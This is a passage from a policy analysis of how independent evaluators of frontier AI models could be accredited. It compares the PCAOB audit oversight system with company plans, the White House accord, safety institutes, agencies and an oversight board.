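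Even a limit on how much an auditor may earn from one client is hard to set. Other professions often cap it at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but a specialist in frontier models may have only three or four possible clients.

### What the plan leaves out

The plan covers general-purpose models within about a year of the best available, and the companies that develop them. It largely excludes open-weight models, because their developers cannot control how people use them. It also excludes businesses that only use other companies' models, and narrow systems that could be dangerous without being generally capable, such as a model trained on biological data. Brundage and his co-authors do not rule out auditing some of these.

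The experts also acknowledge that much of their analysis assumes Western conditions and that extending audits to China would be difficult. This is a big gap because some Chinese developers build frontier models and publish the weights, and an American or European overseer could work as planned without ever seeing those models.

### An earlier call for an oversight board

The idea of an overseer for AI auditors is older than the current debate about frontier models. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and three co-authors at Stanford made the case for one in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper mainly about systems used in fields such as hiring, housing and policing. The paper compared 13 audit systems, from organic food labels to nursing homes. In six of them, the inspected company chose and paid an outside auditor, and all six required that auditor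 to have accreditation or something like it.

The studies they reviewed show why. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to leave testers who fail their cars, and the testers respond by passing more cars. In a review of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and re-checked some of their readings, so central payment may not explain the whole improvement.

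Raji and her co-authors concluded that an oversight board should define auditors' independence, vet them for access to companies' systems and discipline those who break the rules. They wanted accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and campaign groups as well as academics. Companies would have to register audit results, at least in summary, so that they could not hide unfavorable ones.

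The experts preferred accreditation by a professional organisation to licensing by the state. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and studies of accountants, dentists and teachers give mixed evidence that it improves quality. But those studies do not show that accreditation works better. In the six systems that required accreditation, it had the effect of a licence whoever issued it, because auditors could not work without it. One of the six was the auditing of listed companies under the PCAOB, whose record the experts cited in support of an oversight board.

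### How accountants policed themselves

From 1977 the large American accounting firms relied mainly on peer review, organised by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Each firm had another examine its quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board monitored the reviews, but the profession funded it and it could not discipline anyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, could punish auditors but did not inspect them routinely.

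Peer review among audit firms failed in its most important case. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which Andersen published a few weeks after its client Enron went bankrupt. The firms reviewed one another, so none had much reason to be harsh.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system for auditors of listed companies. Congress created the PCAOB as a private non-profit under the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. The Act gave the board four main powers:

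- Registration: a firm may not audit a listed company unless it has registered with the board.
- Inspection: the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years.
- Discipline: it can fine firms and individuals, and bar them from auditing listed companies.
- Funding: it is paid for mainly by a levy on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value.

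The board also took over writing auditing standards from the profession. The Act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and required a new lead partner on each audit every five years.

The levy funds only the overseer, so companies still choose and pay their auditors. But Congress moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. None of the AI proposals described so far requires this, though it would be easy to add.

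### What inspections have found

The PCAOB reports how often its inspectors find an audit seriously deficient, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct in such cases. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the rates probably overstate how common such deficiencies are across all audits. *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025) gives the rates for all firms, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives those for the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

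| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

Two decades after Congress created the board, its inspectors were still finding serious faults in more than a third of the audits they examined. In 2022 the rate was 9% at PwC and 46% at EY, according to Compliance Week.

In 2025 the Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell to 8%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. EY had 3 deficient audits out of 64, down from 18 of 64 a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

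*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) put the probability that chance explained the Big Four's improved results at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits got better, or the PCAOB changed how it inspects or how strict it is. The published rates cannot show which, because they depend on the inspections as well as the audits.

### Whether inspection improves audits

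Some research suggests that inspection improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that inspections raised average quality because weaker auditors left the market. They also cite a comparison in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, who typically audited foreign companies. The second result is suggestive, but auditors in countries that kept the inspectors out may differ in other ways.

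One drawback, as Raji and her co-authors point out, is that detailed rules can lead auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement. Firms may also cheat on inspections. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because the firm had hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. People move between AI developers and evaluators at least as easily, so an AI overseer would need strict rules on such moves from the start.

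The evidence is thin for an institution that costs about $400 million a year.

### The attempt to abolish the board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that the SEC could do the job without a separate organisation. Opponents feared the loss of experienced inspectors. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the provision did not qualify for the special budget process, and the Senate dropped it. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July.

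The 2025 inspections, which had sharply lower deficiency rates, took place in the same year. This timing does not show that the inspectors became lenient, but an overseer threatened with abolition has reasons to avoid conflict with the industry it inspects. An AI overseer would be more vulnerable because it would have fewer supporters than an audit overseer, whose work benefits millions of shareholders who rely on accurate accounts. People spared an AI disaster would never know they had benefited.

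### What AI auditing lacks

The most important thing missing is an agreed set of rules to audit against. An auditor of company accounts judges whether the accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board has written since 1973. If a customer pays in advance for a three-year software subscription, the company normally has to spread the revenue over the three years, so an auditor who finds it all recorded in the first year knows the accounts are wrong.

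The PCAOB writes a different set of rules, on how auditors should work and how much evidence they need. Its inspectors can judge an audit because both sets exist. Brundage and colleagues would have their overseer write the rules for auditors, but they acknowledge that there are no agreed criteria for the AI systems themselves that are detailed enough. Auditors would rely on developers' own policies, the few relevant laws, industry practice and criteria that experts would write for new risks. An inspector could establish that an auditor had gathered too little evidence about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, but would have much more trouble showing that the auditor was wrong to call the remaining risk acceptable.

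AI auditors also lack reliable records. American law requires listed companies to keep accurate records of their transactions, and their auditors work from these. No comparable rule requires AI developers to record every training run or every change to a safeguard. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without independent verification and records made as events happen.

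Another difference is the small number of developers. Thousands of listed companies share the PCAOB's levy, so none has much influence over it. If ten developers split the cost of a $20 million overseer, each would pay $2 million. They could easily afford it, but the overseer's budget would depend on each of them far more than the PCAOB's depends on any listed company. Deficiency rates would also be a poor measure of audit quality, because with ten audits a year, a fall from three deficient audits to one could easily be luck.

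The PCAOB can end a firm's business with listed companies by revoking its registration, because the law requires those companies to use a registered auditor. Without a similar law for AI, an overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and developers could still hire that auditor. Brundage and his co-authors hope that insurers, investors and large customers will temporarily make up for the lack of such a law, and want governments to require audits of the AI they buy. That would put some pressure on developers that sell to governments and large companies, but very little on one that keeps its best models for itself.

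## What the developers and the White House propose

Anthropic and OpenAI both want federal law to require outside evaluation of frontier models, and in autumn 2026 both agreed to have evaluators work inside their offices. Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside auditors. Most of these plans are clearer about what evaluators should see and publish than about who may be an evaluator.

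### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for the US federal government. The proposed rules would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would cover a heavily funded start-up with few customers, whereas the FRONTIER Act would not require such a company to hire an outside reviewer.

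Each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one "qualified independent evaluator" within six months of the law passing. The evaluator would independently assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers could not have major conflicts of interest. To qualify, it would have to certify its independence, which might include disclosing its funding, shareholdings, board seats and staff's employment.

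The evaluator would read the developer's latest risk report and system cards (the documents that describe a model's abilities and safeguards) without redactions. It would get access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish a review of the risk report, covering the rigour of the analysis, any disagreement about the level of risk, and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and material. It would have to protect confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it would have the right to publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's behaviour.

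Anthropic is less specific about how evaluators would be recognised. It wants governments to publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system. Government or a shared industry fund could pay evaluators so that none depends on a single developer. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may seek out the least demanding evaluator. To counter this, it proposes that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

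Six months is too short to set up licences or ratings, so developers would almost certainly choose their first evaluators themselves. But an agency could later object that an evaluator was unqualified, not independent enough, or given too little time or access. Under the version of the framework with the strongest enforcement, the developer could then be fined or barred from releasing more covered models until it corrected the fault. These penalties would give developers a much stronger reason to choose carefully than Illinois's first fine of up to $1 million.

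One optional safeguard against government overreach would let the agency block a model as too dangerous only if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment had already found a significant risk of catastrophe. A lenient evaluator would then remove the government's main ground for intervening, unless the agency could show that the evaluator was unfit. Policymakers who adopt this option would need to settle who qualifies as an evaluator before the first evaluations.

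Under the framework, compliance would give developers no immunity or presumption in court, unlike under the 2025 versions of California's SB 813. Anthropic would support Congress overriding state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and it says Congress could then take over evaluator licensing. A federal scheme might therefore replace California's designation scheme.

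### What changed Anthropic's mind

In 2024 Anthropic held that a testing regime needed prototypes first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, why the company had not asked for more. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. So Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the disclosures to help legislators target the right risks later.

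Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments and companies. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. He would model regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the private option a "regulatory markets" approach, the name of Hadfield and Clark's theory.

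Mythos is good evidence that one of the four risks is real, but it does not show that anyone can measure the other three. Doubt about how to test was half of the original reason for waiting, and Anthropic concedes in the framework that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Amodei's better argument is that Congress can take several years to act, and he fears that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology. If he is right, waiting for good tests before writing any rules would leave governments with neither when they need them.

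The aviation model is also stricter on evaluators than the framework. It requires the government to authorise and inspect private testers, which amounts to licensing them, while the framework only proposes that governments explore licensing. The FAA is a mixed example, though, because it let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX itself.

### OpenAI's national rules

OpenAI's plan for mandatory national rules, also from June 2026, would give the central test to government by requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out in its critique of the plan that CAISI could not stop a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

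Private assessors would do other parts of the work, but the market for them hardly exists yet. The institute suggested that with only about five frontier developers, a government service might be faster and more independent. This argument is strong at the industry's current size, but it would weaken if CAISI's budget stayed small or the number of developers grew to dozens.

OpenAI has published more about what evaluators should report than about who should qualify as an evaluator. In its guidance on trustworthy evaluations, OpenAI says each report should specify the claim the test was meant to examine. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds to the list the system tested, the tools and software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A specialist could use such a list to spot a bad test, but an incompetent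 evaluator could still fill in every item, so the list would work best as one of an accreditor's criteria.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", a promise that did not depend on Congress. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

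Amodei compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. He also cited METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. His objection to the comparison is sound, because bank supervisors have legal authority and report to a regulator. METR's work still has value, as its public disagreement with Anthropic over the risk report showed two months later.

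The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

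METR's embedded team started at Anthropic by 15 October. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the removed material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

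METR was the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is creating several levels of access. New evaluators start with narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic decides who moves up, so this is in effect a small private accreditation scheme run by the company under evaluation, and an evaluator that wants to be promoted has a reason to please the company.

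Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and acknowledged that nobody had set standards for access, reporting or funding. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it could probably pass Anthropic's test of financial independence, but it would fail the test that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which would exclude firms with other significant business with the developer.

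OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce stated that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff were due to start in early December. They can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and what it received. Transluce takes no payment. It may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

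Apollo Research's six-person team works under a similar agreement. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This requirement will probably deter employees from raising serious complaints.

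OpenAI's relations with its staff were already tense. In the autumn it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

METR has more freedom at OpenAI than these rules might suggest. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, which is OpenAI's largest so far for reinforcement learning (training by reward), but METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's position is the most unusual. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An accreditor would want to know about such an offer and whether OpenAI might repeat it.

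### The White House accord

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. One provision, quoted by CNBC, encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and left open questions about the evaluators' funding, access and reporting.

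In practice the companies have selected their own evaluators. The word "partner" fits that arrangement, but it is an odd word for an auditor, who needs some distance from the company to be useful. A developer could also apparently satisfy the phrase "auditor or evaluator" with either an accountant who checked its paperwork or a laboratory that ran one test.

The accord was less forceful than the administration's other recent actions. In June it effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, which called the result a de facto licensing scheme. So the White House has been willing to judge individual models without saying who is qualified to test them. President Trump has since praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

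Two signatories have acted publicly. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access in October, and OpenAI cited it in November, adding that it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI's four assessments met the accord, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's promise of employee-level access. The accord demands so little that a programme can satisfy it and still fall well short of what Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered two weeks earlier. It is less clear what the other four signatories have done.

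### How much choice the company keeps

| Plan | Who picks the evaluator | Who decides whether it is qualified | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developer, perhaps an agency in high-stakes cases | An agency, through a licence, a rating or a later review | Needs a law |
| Amodei's June essay | Open; the government might do the tests itself | Government authorises and inspects private testers | Needs a law |
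| OpenAI's June plan | Fixed as CAISI for the test before release; unclear for private assessors | Unclear for private assessors | Needs a law |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer | Contract |
| White House accord | Developer, in practice | Developer, in practice | Voluntary |

The developers would stop choosing their own evaluators only under a law that does not exist. This is understandable for licensing, because a company can't credibly license itself, but less so for how evaluators are paid and assigned. Without an act of Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI could pay into a common fund, or let someone else match evaluators to developers from a list that both accepted. Both already work with METR. A jointly funded pool would still leave out any developer that preferred to choose its own evaluators, but it would test two of Anthropic's own ideas before legislators had to decide whether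 to impose them.

Besides choosing the evaluator, the developer controls what the evaluator can examine. OpenAI chose which training run METR would study, which staff Apollo could question and which evaluations Transluce could read. An accredited evaluator would face the same limits unless accreditation came with a rule on access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access and resources, or if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. Of the plans in the table, Anthropic's framework deals with this best, because giving an evaluator too little time or access would itself count as a violation by the developer.

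## Accreditation bodies, safety institutes or a new agency: who should accredit

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves which evaluators are qualified. That decision could instead go to a national accreditation body such as UKAS, a government safety institute that already tests models, a state or federal agency, or an oversight board created for the purpose. An accreditor needs the expertise to judge tests of frontier models, enough independence from developers and politicians to refuse either, and some power to enforce its decisions. It should also be reasonably quick and cheap, and its decisions are more useful if other countries accept them.

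### National accreditation bodies

The UK government made a largely commercial case for UKAS in its 2025 roadmap. Accreditation would give an assurance firm a mark of credibility, and customers could search for accredited certifiers through CertCheck, a UKAS tool. Because the standards are international, a British firm could also use its accreditation to win work abroad.

Independence seems a better argument for UKAS. It does not test models and needs no favours from the companies that build them. Its fees come from laboratories, inspectors and certifiers across the economy, so it could turn down a frontier evaluator without losing much income. Ministers have little reason to care which laboratories it approves, though that might change if one of those laboratories could embarrass a large AI company.

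UKAS would have to rely on outside technical experts. It can withdraw accreditation, but it cannot stop an evaluator from working or make a developer cooperate with one. International recognition would also be less useful here than in other fields. Accreditation bodies accept one another's decisions because a water laboratory in Germany does much the same work as one in Britain. Evaluators of frontier models have no common method yet, so a foreign regulator would learn little from a British certificate.

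### Government safety institutes

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggested that safety institutes or other public bodies could accredit evaluators after reviewing their internal governance and checking that they follow set standards. The institute would endorse good evaluators without excluding the rest. Unlike UKAS, it could also negotiate access on their behalf, so that a small group would not have to bargain with the company it was about to test. The memo's co-authors include staff of UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, so some of them know these negotiations at first hand.

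The June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act would have had an institute, CAISI, license IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called this a "quasi-regulatory role" and noted that the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST. CAISI would have received $100 million a year for three years, plus the licence fees, according to Roll Call. The July bill gave the licensing role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce instead.

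The institutes' main strength is expertise. UK AISI has tested dozens of models, so its specialists would know whether an applicant's results were plausible. AISI also pointed out that state evaluators can draw on national security information, which most private evaluators never see.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has legal power over developers or evaluators. Both see unreleased models because developers agree to show them. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. CAISI writes voluntary guidelines, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The House science committee advanced a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*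 (2026), but the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

CAISI is too poorly funded to take on a large new task. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI has also just received another £120 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for at most ten.

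CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The body was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became CAISI, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (National Law Review, 2026, *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program*).

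In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people cited by the Associated Press thought the move might bring CAISI more prominence and money, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

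Both may turn out to be right, but an accreditor needs a reputation for fairness more than it needs prominence. The administration's handling of individual models gives some reason to worry about fairness. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* asked whether officials who restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 would have issued a similar order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the think tank considered similarly capable, or were predisposed to punish Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute also thought the government had acted through an informal, ad hoc process. These criticisms concerned models, but officials could favor some evaluators over others in the same way.

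The British institute has been more stable. Its name and department have changed too, but its funding has grown and it has kept testing models. It still answers to ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

### A state or federal agency

Supporters of an ordinary government agency start from its legal power to both impose a duty on developers and check evaluators. California is moving in this direction. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that included Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar behind regulatory markets. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. In September, Newsom had already ordered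 state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. If legislators adopt the testing requirement, developers would have to buy testing, and California's designations could start to determine who gets that work.

Anthropic has also chosen an agency, at least in a draft bill that it gave privately to members of Congress in the autumn, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The company's June framework had asked governments to explore licences and ratings. Registration could be much weaker than either, depending on what Commerce checked before listing an evaluator.

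Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), quotes Maloy promising "an outside set of eyes" on developers' work but does not mention who would accredit the evaluators.

A new agency would start with less technical skill than the institutes. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the federal bill, argues that the government should license private verifiers rather than run the tests itself because adequate tests do not exist yet. The lack of tests is a decent reason to let several groups experiment, but it also makes the licensor's job harder, because officials would have to recognise a good new method without a finished one to compare it with.

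They would also recruit from a small pool. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, recommended that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. One of its writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a third works for the evaluator Transluce. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. A state can hire such people, but its assessors will often know the applicants and their clients, so it will need strict rules on when they must recuse themselves.

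An agency's political independence depends on how the law sets it up. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who issues licences, and that official would have no fixed term. The current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited White House officials to co-manage CAISI around April, according to the same October report. A licensing office in his department would be open to the same pressure.

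Congress could create a separate authority instead. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a National AI Charter Authority funded by charter fees and advised by a bipartisan council of state attorneys general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It would charter AI companies and manage federal testing. Her framework does not have it accredit evaluators, but the funding model and the council would suit an accreditor fairly well. However, an accreditor could become dependent on a few large developers if they paid most of its fees.

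### An oversight board

Brundage and colleagues proposed a non-profit board that would answer to several governments and inspect evaluators' finished work. It would avoid most of these problems and is in principle the best of the four options, but it does not exist, and no bill in Congress or California would create it.

A board can be set up quickly once a law has passed. The PCAOB began limited inspections in 2003, the year after Congress created it. But Congress acted because Enron and other frauds had cost voters their savings. An international board would also need several governments to agree on its members and budget, and they might appoint people mainly to protect their own companies.

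| | National accreditation body | Safety institute | State or federal agency | Oversight board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in frontier testing | Borrowed from outside | High at UK AISI, thin at CAISI | Low at first | Potentially high |
| Distance from developers | Large | Small while access is voluntary | Fairly large, apart from lobbying | Depends on who pays |
| Distance from politicians | Large | Small for CAISI, moderate for UK AISI | Small unless the law protects it | Fairly large, but legislators could abolish it |
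| Power to compel and revoke | Can withdraw its own recognition | The same | As strong as the law makes it | As strong as the law makes it |
| Likely time to a first decision | One to two years | Perhaps months for a narrow scheme | 2028 in California; a year or more federally | A year after a law, which may take many |
| Cost | Low; applicants pay | Moderate; taxpayers pay | Millions of dollars a year | Tens of millions, from a levy |
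| Acceptance abroad | Good in other fields | Possible among allied institutes | Weak | Good if several governments join |

Several of these entries are rough estimates. The time for an institute assumes it would write its own criteria, as Singapore did in five months for its testers.

### When the accreditor also tests models

The institutes' skill comes from testing models, but this also makes them awkward accreditors, because they would be judging groups that do the same work as their own staff. Suppose UK AISI tests a model and finds that it cannot break into a well-defended network, and a month later a non-profit shows that the model can. If the non-profit then applied to renew its accreditation, the institute's staff might be fair, but they would be assessing people who had just exposed their mistake.

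There is also a subtler bias towards familiar methods. UK AISI created Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, and uses it for its own tests. Its assessors would find an application built on Inspect easier to check than one built on something else, so evaluators would drift towards the institute's methods and share any blind spots in them.

The most serious problem is dependence on developers, who can cut off access that they give voluntarily. If an institute accredited an evaluator that a developer disliked, or withdrew accreditation from one that the developer had hired, the developer could delay access to its next model or allow fewer days of testing, without making a threat. UK AISI has described being a "constructive partner" to developers as one of the benefits of independent evaluation. That relationship is useful in testing but would be uncomfortable for an accreditor.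 CAISI has a further difficulty because OpenAI, whose models it tests, has publicly asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

The June draft would have combined these jobs in CAISI, which would have licensed the verifiers, written the guidelines and evaluated AI systems itself. As far as the public record shows, no institute has yet accredited a frontier evaluator, so there is no evidence of how one would behave as an accreditor. The accreditation field considers the risk serious enough that ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from offering the services they accredit.

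### Dividing the work

One reply is that a single body can keep its evaluation and accreditation work apart, with separate staff and managers and an outside panel for appeals. NIST, for example, calibrates instruments for customers, while its accreditation programme, NVLAP, accredits private laboratories that do the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise approves penetration testers while doing technical work of its own.

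Putting testing and accreditation in separate divisions could deal with rivalry between testers if the institute is big enough. UK AISI could probably staff two divisions, but CAISI could not. Separation would do much less to protect the institute's access to models, because the director who needs a developer's next model would still be responsible for the division that had just annoyed that developer. NIST can keep its functions apart partly because its calibration customers have nothing it badly needs.

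A law requiring developers to give the institute access would remove most of this problem. The EU's AI Office is closer to that position because, under the AI Act, it can request access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. It could therefore accredit evaluators with less conflict of interest than either institute, though its small evaluation unit would have to drop other work.

The alternative is a hybrid, in which a safety institute would write the technical criteria and an accreditation body would apply them, so the institute would never have to judge rival evaluators. The institute would publish its criteria for comment, so outsiders could object if the criteria favoured its own methods. In Britain, UKAS would contribute independence and standing abroad, and UK AISI would contribute the technical knowledge that UKAS lacks.

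In the United States, NIST already houses both an AI safety institute (CAISI) and a laboratory accreditation program (NVLAP). On 24 November, NIST asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps people with a task. If NIST finishes the guidance, NVLAP could turn parts of it into requirements for laboratories, though the announcement does not commit NVLAP to doing so.

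Under the hybrid, written criteria would still leave a lot to the assessor, including whether a new test is any good. UKAS or NVLAP would probably ask the institute to lend it experts, which would bring back the conflict of interest. This seems manageable if an expert is recused whenever the institute has tested the same model as the applicant.

Speed is harder to fix, since the comment period on the NIST draft alone lasts 90 days, a long time in this field. The institute would do better to write general requirements, such as how an evaluator must check its own scoring, and leave particular tests to the evaluators.

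The last weakness of a hybrid accreditor is that neither half can compel anyone, so developers could decline to hire even the excellent evaluators it certifies. Legislators would have to require developers to use accredited evaluators. With that requirement, the hybrid looks like the most practical choice in Britain, where both halves work. In the United States, whether it is the most practical choice depends on whether CAISI's experts can write criteria without White House approval.

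### One evaluator, four applications

Suppose all four routes were open to the small Oakland non-profit that tests whether new models can break into computer networks.

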